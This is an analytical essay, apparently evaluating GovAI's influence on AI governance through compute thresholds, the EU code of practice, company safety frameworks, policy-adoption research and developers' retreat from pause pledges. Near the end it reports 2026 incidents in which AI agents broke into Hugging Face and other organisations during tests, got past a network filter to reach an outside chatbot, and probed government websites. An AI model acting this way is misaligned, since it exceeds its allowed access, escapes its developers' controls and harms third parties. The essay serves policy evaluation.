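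GovAI's leading paper on compute thresholds appeared about five months after the EU's agreement and more than six months after Biden's order, so it can't have led to either threshold. The laws influenced the paper. Someone who knew only that GovAI had written it and that two major governments had adopted compute thresholds could easily conclude that the paper had influenced the laws.

The July 2023 paper came early enough to influence the EU, but the EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in GovAI's appendix. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at the EU's threshold and about $70 million at GovAI's, so the EU's rule covers considerably smaller projects. Other groups were also proposing stricter rules for the largest models that autumn, as was the Spanish government, which was negotiating for the member states. GovAI's researchers may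 have contributed through conversations that left no public record, but the published texts give little reason to think they did.

Heim and Koessler could still have influenced later rules, and one of their recommendations offers a clear test of whether they did. They recommend that governments count only the computation used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, because they worry that companies would otherwise have to measure and report again for every modified version. The AI Act also counts later stages such as fine-tuning, as do the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 and the law on advanced AI that California passed that September. The Commission had to follow the Act, but California's legislators went against GovAI's advice when they were free to take it.

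### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act sets out in general terms what developers of the most capable models must do. A code of practice describes how they can do it, and companies that sign and follow the code can more easily prove that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code for the EU's AI Office between September 2024 and July 2025. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part in four working groups.

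Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of the working group on companies' internal risk management and governance, so he helped write the text. This put him in a much stronger position than an outsider who sends in comments. The group's chair was Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and the other vice-chair was Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who had written papers with GovAI's staff.

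The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025. At least three things changed between these versions in the area that Anderljung's group covered.

The first draft of the code asked companies to make executives and board members responsible for the most serious risks, but gave little detail. Under the final code, someone on the board oversees the risks, managers are responsible for them, a separate function supports and monitors the managers, and someone else, such as an internal audit function, checks whether the whole system works.

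The rules on outside assessment became weaker late in the drafting. The March draft had a separate commitment to have independent assessors examine a model before its release, with some exceptions. The final code puts this requirement in an appendix. A company can skip outside assessment if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searched for qualified assessors and found none.

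Protection for employees who report problems also became less prominent. It was a separate commitment in March, but in July it was one item in a list of ways a company can promote a healthy attitude to risk. Over the same four months, the experts cut the number of safety and security commitments from 16 to 10, mostly by merging them.

The division of responsibilities is the part of the final code that GovAI has the best claim to have influenced. Jonas Schuett, of GovAI, argued in 2023 that AI developers should have internal auditors who report to the board. He had also written about the division of labour between managers, risk specialists and auditors. The code closely matches this work. But banks have been organised this way for many years, and auditors' associations promote the model in every industry, so a lawyer who knew financial regulation could have written the same paragraph without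 having heard of GovAI.

The drafts don't show who was responsible for each change. Every version went out for comment, and the developers had their own meetings with the chairs. The AI Office could also ask for changes, and it had to produce a code that large companies would sign. When a requirement became weaker, company influence is the obvious explanation, but the experts may have decided on their own that there were too few qualified assessors.

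Still, Anderljung almost certainly had some influence on the code's text, since he spent ten months as one of three people in charge of a working group. But we don't know how much better or worse the code would have been with someone else in his place. The AI Office would have appointed another expert on corporate governance, probably from the same small community and with many of the same opinions.

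Anderljung and his colleagues told the White House in 2023 that outside experts should scrutinise the most capable models. If that was his own view, the final code gave him only part of what he wanted. GovAI reports that he served as vice-chair, but not which arguments he won or lost. The AI Office presumably has the working drafts with comments, which would show this better than any interview.

### Safety frameworks

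GovAI gave some developers feedback on their safety frameworks in 2024 and again in 2025. It doesn't name the companies or say what they changed.

GovAI's work on safety frameworks did not lead to the first ones. When GovAI published its rubric for grading frameworks in September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, and 16 companies had promised at the Seoul summit to write their own.

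Among outside groups, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has the best claim to have influenced company policies. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it thanked METR (then called ARC Evals) for originating the approach that inspired the policy and for helping with its tests for autonomous capabilities. Acknowledgements are normally poor evidence of influence, but this one is better than most because Anthropic named the idea and gave METR credit that Anthropic could have kept. METR also explained the idea publicly that month and later published comparisons of what different companies' policies had in common.

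The developers' own staff knew which tests were feasible, wrote the policies and got managers to approve them. GovAI contributed to the earlier thinking, as its researchers co-wrote the 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks with Dafoe and others at DeepMind. People from several companies also co-wrote that paper, so it is impossible to say whether the idea passed from GovAI to the developers or the other way round.

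GovAI could have had more effect on later versions of companies' safety frameworks. Its rubric grades a framework from A to F on each of seven criteria, which cover, among other things, whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. In November 2024, GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute held a conference on these frameworks. GovAI reports that 100 people from companies, universities and civil society attended and that the programme included 51 papers.

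The conference was well timed, since the companies had promised to publish their frameworks by February 2025. Several did so for the first time that month, and Google DeepMind published a revised one. People drafting a policy in November could have used what they learned at the conference within weeks, but attendance figures can't show that they did. A participant's account of changing a threshold after a talk would be stronger evidence of influence than all 51 papers.

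GovAI's researchers have also criticised company policies. In 2025 they analysed clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and GovAI says they identified concerns with this approach. GovAI names no company that removed such a clause. If none did, this advice has failed so far, and that failure should be weighed against GovAI's successes elsewhere.

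### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer could argue that its model can't do much harm in cyberattacks because it fails at the tasks an attacker would need help with. GovAI researchers wrote about safety cases for AI in 2024, some of the time with the UK AI Safety Institute, and published a template for this argument about cyberattacks.

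Safety cases predate GovAI's October 2024 paper on them. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, and other researchers published a long report on safety cases for advanced AI in March 2024. The UK's AI Safety Institute was also developing its own approach.

In this case, a company's policy did change in a way consistent with the research having had an influence. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework did not require a safety case. Under the February 2025 version, a model that has reached one of the danger thresholds can go on general release only after the company's governance body has judged the safety case adequate. GovAI's papers and the conference came between the two versions.

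It is therefore plausible that GovAI influenced the change, but just as plausible that the UK institute or the earlier researchers did. Google DeepMind also employs safety researchers who read all of this work and could have proposed the change themselves. GovAI may have helped by explaining how to write such a document, which is useful to a company that likes the idea but has never written one. To find out, one would have to ask the people who revised the framework which papers they used and what they would have written without those papers.

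### Outside assessors inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to working with embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations and assess the company's work from within. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

GovAI's work on outside oversight of AI developers came early enough to have influenced Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers studied how independent parties could review whether developers keep to their safety frameworks. They also wrote about supervision, in which a regulator monitors a company continuously instead of only punishing it afterwards. GovAI planned more research for 2026 on auditing developers, and by that spring it had analysed embedding outside assessors.

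No known public document connects GovAI's analysis with Anthropic's decision. Personal connections between the two organisations are easy to find. One of GovAI's 2025 fellows went to work at Anthropic. Nitarshan Rajkumar of Anthropic's international policy staff, who had written papers with GovAI's researchers, spoke on a panel at GovAI's London office in November 2025. But AI governance is such a small field that one could find similar connections between Anthropic and almost any organisation in it. These connections show how GovAI's ideas could have reached Anthropic, but they are not evidence that this happened.

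Other explanations are at least as good. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts by GovAI's researchers, 98% agreed that developers of the most advanced AI should have outsiders audit and test their models. Such broad support makes it hard to credit one later paper with a company's decision to do so. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, has since founded an institute to promote independent audits of AI companies. The basic idea is also much older than AI. American regulators have kept inspectors at nuclear power plants and examiners inside large banks for decades.

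Anthropic also had its own reasons to act that month. Rogue AI agents were in the news, governments were threatening to intervene, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A promise to give outsiders access would have been attractive even if nobody had written a paper about it.

On present evidence, this case should not count as a success for GovAI. That could change if, for example, an early draft of Anthropic's terms for the evaluators turned out to follow GovAI's analysis on an unusual point, such as who chooses the evaluators or what they may publish.

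### Counting the advice that nobody took

These cases are a biased sample because they include only ideas that somebody adopted. If one centre makes ten recommendations, another makes two hundred, and governments adopt five from each, both centres can list five successes. Readers who see only the lists can't tell that governments adopted half of the first centre's recommendations but only 2.5% of the second's.

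GovAI's public record includes a good deal of advice that was not adopted or has no known result. Half of the ten recommendations in the table above did not appear in Biden's order in any form. GovAI's report for 2024 lists five pieces of policy advice by its researchers, all for the American government, but doesn't give the outcome of any of them. One was a comment on proposed rules for reporting large training runs and computing clusters, and the government never finalised those rules. The report also mentions the workshop on Britain's planned AI bill, but ministers then postponed the bill.

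Even a complete count of successes and failures would not be enough, because governments adopt some recommendations that they would have adopted anyway. Suppose that a centre makes 40 recommendations and officials adopt 10 of them, or 25%. If officials also adopt 25% of comparable proposals that the centre did not support, its support probably made no difference. If they adopt only 10% of those, the centre may be responsible for about six of its ten successes:

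40 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 6.

Comparing adoption rates only works if the two sets of proposals are similar. A centre that knows what officials are planning can recommend exactly that and achieve an adoption rate close to 100% without having any influence. Funding centres according to their adoption rates would encourage this. Ambitious advice is adopted less often but changes more when it is, so a low rate can be a good sign.

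Some recommendations that seem to have failed are adopted later. Biden's order did not require outsiders to examine AI models, but less than two years later the EU's code did, with exceptions. If GovAI's researchers helped keep the idea under discussion, an evaluator who stopped looking in October 2023 would have missed their contribution. But if a centre can wait indefinitely for its ideas to succeed, it never has to admit that one has failed. A fair evaluation would set a deadline for each recommendation in advance.

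GovAI is well placed to publish a record of its recommendations, because it has its old submissions and knows which officials replied. For each recommendation, it could give the date, the eventual decision and the names of others who had asked for the same thing. Some entries would have to stay vague to protect confidentiality, but not those for advice already on its website.

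## How often evidence and advice change officials' decisions in other fields

None of the AI cases shows what officials would have done without GovAI's advice, and we can't learn this from think tanks' claims about their own influence. In a 2024 survey reported in On Think Tanks' *Think Tanks and Impact* (2025), 77% of think tanks said they had directly influenced specific policies in the previous five years, but the survey had no question about how they could show it. Their claims could all be true even if advice rarely changes decisions. A think tank that makes 20 recommendations in five years, each with an independent 7% chance of changing a decision, has about a 77% chance (1 − 0.93²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

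Between 2009 and 2019 a group of funders put over £100 million into think tanks in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Taylor (2022), in *Evaluating Capacity-Strengthening Impact*, recalls that the funders discussed measuring what these think tanks would have achieved without the money. They could have followed the applicants they had turned down, much as Linos and her colleagues did with finalists for government fellowships, but the programme judged this unrealistic. The best controlled evidence therefore comes from much smaller decisions, such as whether a town reminds people to pay their taxes.

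### Telling mayors about research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a 2016 convention, shortly before their new terms began. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described studies in which such letters had increased payment, showed a template and handed out a short summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

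Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns. In the control group, 32% of towns used some kind of tax reminder. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. Being invited raised it by about 4 points, because most invited mayors did not attend.

The estimate of the effect of attending is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Tax officials' answers showed the same 10-point effect as the full sample, so the result probably doesn't come from mayors telling interviewers what they wanted to hear. But the research may not have persuaded anyone. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation to send letters might have worked just as well. The recommendation was also easy to accept, because the letters are cheap, bring in money and offend almost nobody.

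Without a control group, an adviser can easily claim too much credit. If a think tank had briefed 100 such mayors, it would later have found about 42 of their towns using tax reminders, but only about 10 because of the briefing. Similarly, President Biden's order adopted five GovAI recommendations at least in part, but it might have included some of them without GovAI's advice.

A later experiment, which Max Crowley and colleagues reported in 2021, tested longer contact. It connected randomly chosen offices in the US Congress with researchers on child and family policy. These offices used research more in the bills they introduced than the control group did. This is good evidence that personal contact affects what legislators read and write, but weaker evidence that it affects policy, because most bills never become law and a legislator can cite research to support a bill she already wanted.

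### Why cities dropped changes that worked

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) examines what 30 American cities did with the results of their own experiments. Between 2015 and 2019 the cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services. Most tested whether a new letter, postcard or email would get more people to do something, such as pay an overdue bill or turn up for a police recruitment exam. The researchers later asked every department involved whether it had kept using the new version.

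The cities adopted a tested version in only 20 of the 73 cases (27%), although the conditions for adoption were unusually good. The departments had wanted the trials and helped design them, and the team had dealt with legal and political objections beforehand.

| Factor | Adopted if yes | Adopted if no |
|---|---|---|
| City was already sending the letter or message before the trial | 67% | 12% |
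| Effect was in the top third of all trials (no = bottom third) | 38% | 17% |
| A city employee who had worked on the trial was still in the department | 33% | 19% |
| City was larger than the median | 32% | 22% |
| Trial found a statistically significant improvement (no = no improvement at all) | 30% | 25% |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant. DellaVigna and colleagues explain it by separating the decision to send anything from the decision about what to write. A department that posts a letter every year has staff and a routine for it, so it only has to replace the text. If the letter was created only for the trial, someone had to make it part of the department's regular work. Usually nobody did, and the department went back to sending nothing. The gap was about the same for emails, so postage doesn't explain it.

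Before the results were public, 118 forecasters, most of them researchers, predicted that an existing letter would raise adoption by 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55 points.

When a trial had modified an existing letter, the strength of the evidence did seem to affect whether cities adopted the new version. They adopted nine of the ten versions with statistically significant benefits and five of the other eleven. The numbers are small, but good research seems to help officials choose between options when they already have to make a decision.

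The researchers also asked city officials what would help them adopt successful changes. The officials said that higher priority from decision-makers would help most, ahead of money, staff and training. They rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as the least helpful. One said that even employees who value evaluation neglect it if their manager doesn't expect it. This suggests that a governance research centre may achieve more by persuading a minister to make a subject a priority than by giving her officials a better paper.

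The study's main weakness is that it did not randomly assign which cities had existing letters, so the departments that had them may have differed in other ways. The gap remained, though, in comparisons of trials within the same city. The 27% adoption rate also doesn't measure the effect of the evidence, because cities adopted a quarter of the versions that had shown no benefit.

DellaVigna and colleagues cite similar results from a study of 41 projects funded by the American aid agency USAID, 24% of which reached more than a million people. Projects that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build one, though they may also have been cheaper.

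These studies provide much less evidence about the effects of cost, timing and political support. Both the Brazilian and the American experiments tested cheap changes that met little opposition, so they can't show how quickly uptake falls when a change is expensive or strongly opposed. All the Brazilian mayors heard the advice just before a new term, which was probably a good time, and nobody tested the same advice at a bad time. The On Think Tanks article names timing and political will as conditions for success, which is plausible, but this is the writer's opinion and wasn't measured.

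### How officials weigh evidence

Even officials who read research may misjudge it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices, and by video call. Only about a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Each person estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to poor families, would raise school enrolment, and gave probabilities for different results. They then saw study results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals, and answered again.

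People changed their minds more after good news than after equally bad news. They also paid too little attention to the uncertainty in the results, although the evidence for this second bias was less consistent. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after reading six typical studies, someone with both biases would expect an effect about 9% too large and have a range of plausible effects about 31% too narrow. The policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

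The evidence still affected how people wanted to spend money. In another part of the experiment, 308 participants divided a small real budget between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the experimenters would carry out one randomly chosen answer. Those who saw estimates one percentage point higher gave cash payments about 7 percentage points more of the budget. Wide confidence intervals reduced that share by about 8 points. But participants could allocate this money alone and within minutes, whereas officials at work need colleagues to agree. The experiment did not track participants' later decisions at work.

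Hjort and colleagues ran a similar test with 764 Brazilian local officials, most of them mayors. The officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the result of one study, and about three-quarters changed their views at least somewhat when they saw it. Unlike the people at the development banks, they did not favour good news, so that bias may not be general. But they gave large studies too little extra weight.

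The neglect of uncertainty is the more worrying result for AI governance. Righetti's estimate of how much AI could raise the risk of an epidemic came with a wide range, and an official may remember only the headline number. Vivalt and Coville found that people judged precision better when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, but that is little help with a forecast based on expert judgement.

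### The ozone layer and missile defence

Advocates of expert advice can point to larger successes than tax letters. The best known is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which committed governments to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas argued that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials had influenced the timing and strictness of the rules, mainly by persuading the American government and DuPont, the largest CFC producer.

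Other scholars give the experts less credit. Karen Litfin pointed out in 1994 that the science did not settle which policy to adopt, and that people on different sides used it selectively. She thought the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, published in 1985, made drastic action acceptable, even though scientists had not yet established what caused the hole. Economic interests also helped. American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country joined in, and DuPont could hope to sell the substitutes.

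Nobody seriously disputes that the scientists were indispensable, because without them governments would not have known there was a problem. People disagree about how much the experts' advocacy contributed beyond the discovery itself. GovAI's work mostly resembles the advocacy and the drafting, so using the whole treaty as a comparison would overstate GovAI's influence.

Nuclear arms control also offers a more encouraging example than the failed 1946 plan that Dafoe describes. Around 1960 a group of American strategists and scientists developed the idea that rivals could make war less likely by limiting certain weapons. Some argued for limiting missile defences, because each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. When the Americans proposed such limits in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected them. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic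 Missile Treaty.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler credits the American experts with creating the idea and bringing it into government. Matthew Evangelista, who studied the Soviet side, also credits private meetings at which American scientists made the case to Soviet colleagues. But missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that the Americans would build better ones. The experts probably helped both governments understand why a deal was in their interest and what it should contain, but they are much less likely to have talked either government into a deal against its interests.

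In both cases the treaty came more than ten years after the idea, and success depended on powerful governments or companies coming to want the same thing. These two cases can't be used to estimate how often expert advice works, because scholars chose to study them for their success.

### What is different about AI

The American cities' experience fits some of the AI cases quite well. When Markus Anderljung helped draft the EU's code of practice, the AI Act already required a code, so somebody was going to write a paragraph on internal audits. Helping to draft it was similar to changing the text of an existing letter. The British AI bill was more like a letter the city had never sent, because ministers still had to decide whether to introduce a bill at all.

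But AI companies have far more reason to fight a licensing rule than anyone has to fight a tax reminder. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington and reported in 2009 that policy on most of them had not changed after four years. When policy did change, it often changed a lot. If AI is similar, an average recommendation will fail more often than in the Brazilian experiment but matter more when it succeeds. Companies can also help a proposal, as DuPont eventually did. A developer that already tests its models may support a rule that requires its competitors to test theirs.

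Officials also make decisions about AI less often. A city that forgets to use a better letter this year can use it next year, but a legislature that has just passed an AI law may not reopen it for years, and advice that arrives six months late could be useless until then.

On the other hand, GovAI has some advantages over the presenter in Brazil. She had 45 minutes with each mayor, while GovAI can advise the same officials for years and lend them staff. Ministers may also be easier to persuade, because they may have no firm opinion about how to test an AI model, whereas mayors know their towns' taxes reasonably well. Nobody has measured whether these advantages make up for the lobbying. DellaVigna and colleagues list one experiment in which 301 Pakistani deputy ministers received training about AI, but it measured their support for AI in policy, not their later decisions.

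### A range for serious advice

Serious advice here means a specific recommendation from a credible organisation to officials with the power to act on it. In AI governance, one such recommendation plausibly has a 1% to 10% chance of changing a decision.

The upper end of the range is the effect on Brazilian mayors who attended the session. Most AI recommendations should have a smaller effect, because these mayors had chosen to attend and the change was cheap. The lower end is a tenth of the upper end, to allow for cost and organised opposition, but that reduction is a judgement that isn't based on data. The 4% effect of an invitation falls within the range and is a better guide to advice that many officials will never read.

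The chance is higher when officials have already committed to writing a document and the adviser helps draft it. For a single provision in such a document, a chance of up to 30% seems reasonable. That is less than half the 67% adoption rate for existing letters, because the cities had helped design those changes and would probably have made some improvements anyway.

The evidence for these numbers is very weak. The main range depends on one experiment about tax letters, whose margin of error reaches zero. The 30% comes from the result of 21 trials, lowered by guesswork. The numbers also include minor changes to decisions, such as a shorter reporting deadline. The chance of persuading a government to create a regulator it did not want is surely much lower. A range of 0.5% to 20% would be consistent with all of these studies.

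## Whether adopted rules change what developers do

Even if a government or company adopts a rule GovAI proposed, the rule makes AI development safer only if developers act differently because of it. A later government may repeal the rule, the company that wrote it may weaken it, or the companies it applies to may ignore it. A rule that lasted a year and changed nothing looks just as good in GovAI's lists of policy contributions as one that prevented a dangerous release.

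### The repeal of Biden's executive order

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Presidents can issue and revoke such orders without Congress.

The order did affect companies for a while. The White House said in January 2024 that it was making developers of the most powerful systems report their safety test results. But by outside estimates, no model released before the order was revoked had taken more than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train, so the threshold applied to very few projects, if any. The Commerce Department was still working on detailed reporting rules when Trump took office.

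After Biden's executive order was repealed, California adopted its threshold for advanced AI models. The state's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure Biden had used. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and it will be harder to undo than a president's order because a legislature passed it. Supporters of the threshold still lost about a year and the backing of the federal government because of the repeal.

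### How Anthropic weakened its own policy

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop if its safety measures fell behind its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

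Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors didn't match it. It now starts from a lower level and adds stronger protections if other companies do so too, or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic used to promise that at higher capability levels it would protect its models from theft by foreign governments. It now recommends this to the whole industry instead of promising to do it. It kept the protections it already had, including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

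Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, so if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

GovAI published *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by two of its researchers, Williams and Freund. They write that they disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but became more positive on closer reading. Anthropic now promises a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and it publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund would rather have an honest policy than a promise that Anthropic would break under pressure. They also complain that Anthropic still largely assesses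 itself, and they say it should lobby harder for regulation, which they see as the obvious remedy for the problem Anthropic describes.

They were less worried than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The promise to pause always included an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The promise was therefore much weaker well before Anthropic removed it.

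If Williams and Freund are right, the old pledge was worth little even while it was in force, and anyone who counted it as a success for AI governance overestimated it. The pledge also did harm. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so, but he concedes that readers could easily get the impression that it had bound itself.

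Other developers have done the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its seven graders share its fears. One of them, Robert Trager, also holds a post at GovAI. These are good reasons to be cautious about the grades, but the companies' policies are public, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

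Companies don't always explain such changes as openly as Anthropic did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that xAI committed in February 2025 to let outsiders test its safeguards. Six months later, in the new version of its framework, xAI said only that it might show outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or has decided to do less.

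### Promises that companies did not keep

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. This promise is the clearest test of compliance because it is easy to check whether a company has published a document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had published nothing by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai still had no framework in mid-2026.

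Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the summit, so counting 12 of the 20 companies overstates its effect. Nine of the other 17 published one afterwards. Some of these would probably have done so anyway, since their competitors had frameworks and new laws were coming.

Publishing a framework was also easier than making it thorough. Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven scored zero on internal audit, which GovAI's researchers had been recommending since 2023. Many of the gaps were not technically hard to fill, since a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

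These scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less in practice than it promises. Stelling and colleagues found that much of the wording was too vague to tell whether a company had kept its word. If a company writes that it "may consider" a pause, it keeps its word whether or not it pauses.

The companies also promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set, which is much more demanding than publishing a framework. The retreat from pause pledges in 2026 is hard to reconcile with that promise. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless lists Anthropic's Seoul framework as published and substantially implemented. Its entry relies on Anthropic's answers to a survey and covers whether the company follows its current framework, so a company can score well by rewriting the framework first.

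The EU's code of practice has a shorter record. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. In December 2025, when nobody could yet punish companies for falling short of the code, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that companies' practices were below the code's standard.

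Companies may also be unable to follow part of the code fully for now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that they must use outside evaluators only if they can find qualified ones, and that there are still few of them. A company that finds none could therefore comply with the code's text without any outsider having examined its model.

### Laws with penalties

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, 3% would be €1.2 billion. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, a negligible amount for a company of that size.

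California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state regular reports on catastrophic risks. It also makes them liable for breaking their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers less time to report an incident.

| Rule | In force or enforceable from | Time to report a serious incident |
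|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

Some evidence suggests that these laws have changed what developers do. The Future of Life Institute observed that five large developers published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and it can't rewrite that framework as freely as its voluntary policy.

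Reporting may have changed as well. In the institute's survey, which covered the period before June 2026, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although it had already signed the EU code, which contains one. By November, the European commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the Commission, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, she said, and even a large fine can't make a company report an incident it hasn't noticed.

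The Commission began with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August, three weeks after the Commission gained its powers. They covered, among other things, how companies use outside experts to test their models. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe.

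*EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten*, a German summary of a Bloomberg report, says that the European Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but may not open them until January 2027. A spokesman said the Commission had so far only asked for information. The EU can therefore already make developers answer questions, but it has not yet shown that it can make them change how they train or test a model.

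### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most advanced work. If they did so because of their safety frameworks, researchers' years of work on such documents had the intended effect at an important time.

The pauses followed a series of accidents. In mid-July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities and paused its riskier training environments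 for several weeks.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and all tool use by those models.

The strongest evidence that OpenAI's framework influenced the company comes from early August. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in the framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. This was consistent with the framework, which calls for safeguards at that level even during development. But less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Axios reported later in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules because of the attack,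 which suggests that the existing rules had not been enough.

OpenAI's September pause looks like a direct response to an accident in which an agent escaped its restrictions. The company didn't need to measure the model against a capability threshold before pausing.

Anthropic's pledge to pause can't explain what the company did, because it had dropped the pledge six months earlier. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had also removed references to cyber operations, the area in which the accidents happened. A later revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July, but Anthropic's own account in August was about fixing the failures that the accidents had exposed.

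The effect of public pressure is harder to separate from that of the accidents, because the accidents caused the pressure. The EU sent its first formal questions six days after OpenAI announced its August pause, so they can't have prompted the pause, although OpenAI knew that the EU's new powers had just taken effect. By September the pressure was much greater. A senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI announced its pause hours after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI was under the same pressure when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

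The accidents were therefore probably the main cause of all these pauses, though OpenAI's framework helped to shape one of them. Someone who helped OpenAI define its Critical level deserves a little credit for the August pause but none for September's. The episode also suggests that developers' written policies are poor predictors of what they do. Anthropic paused some work after withdrawing its promise to pause, and under the old policy it might well have used the escape clause to avoid pausing.

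### Whether competition undoes the rules

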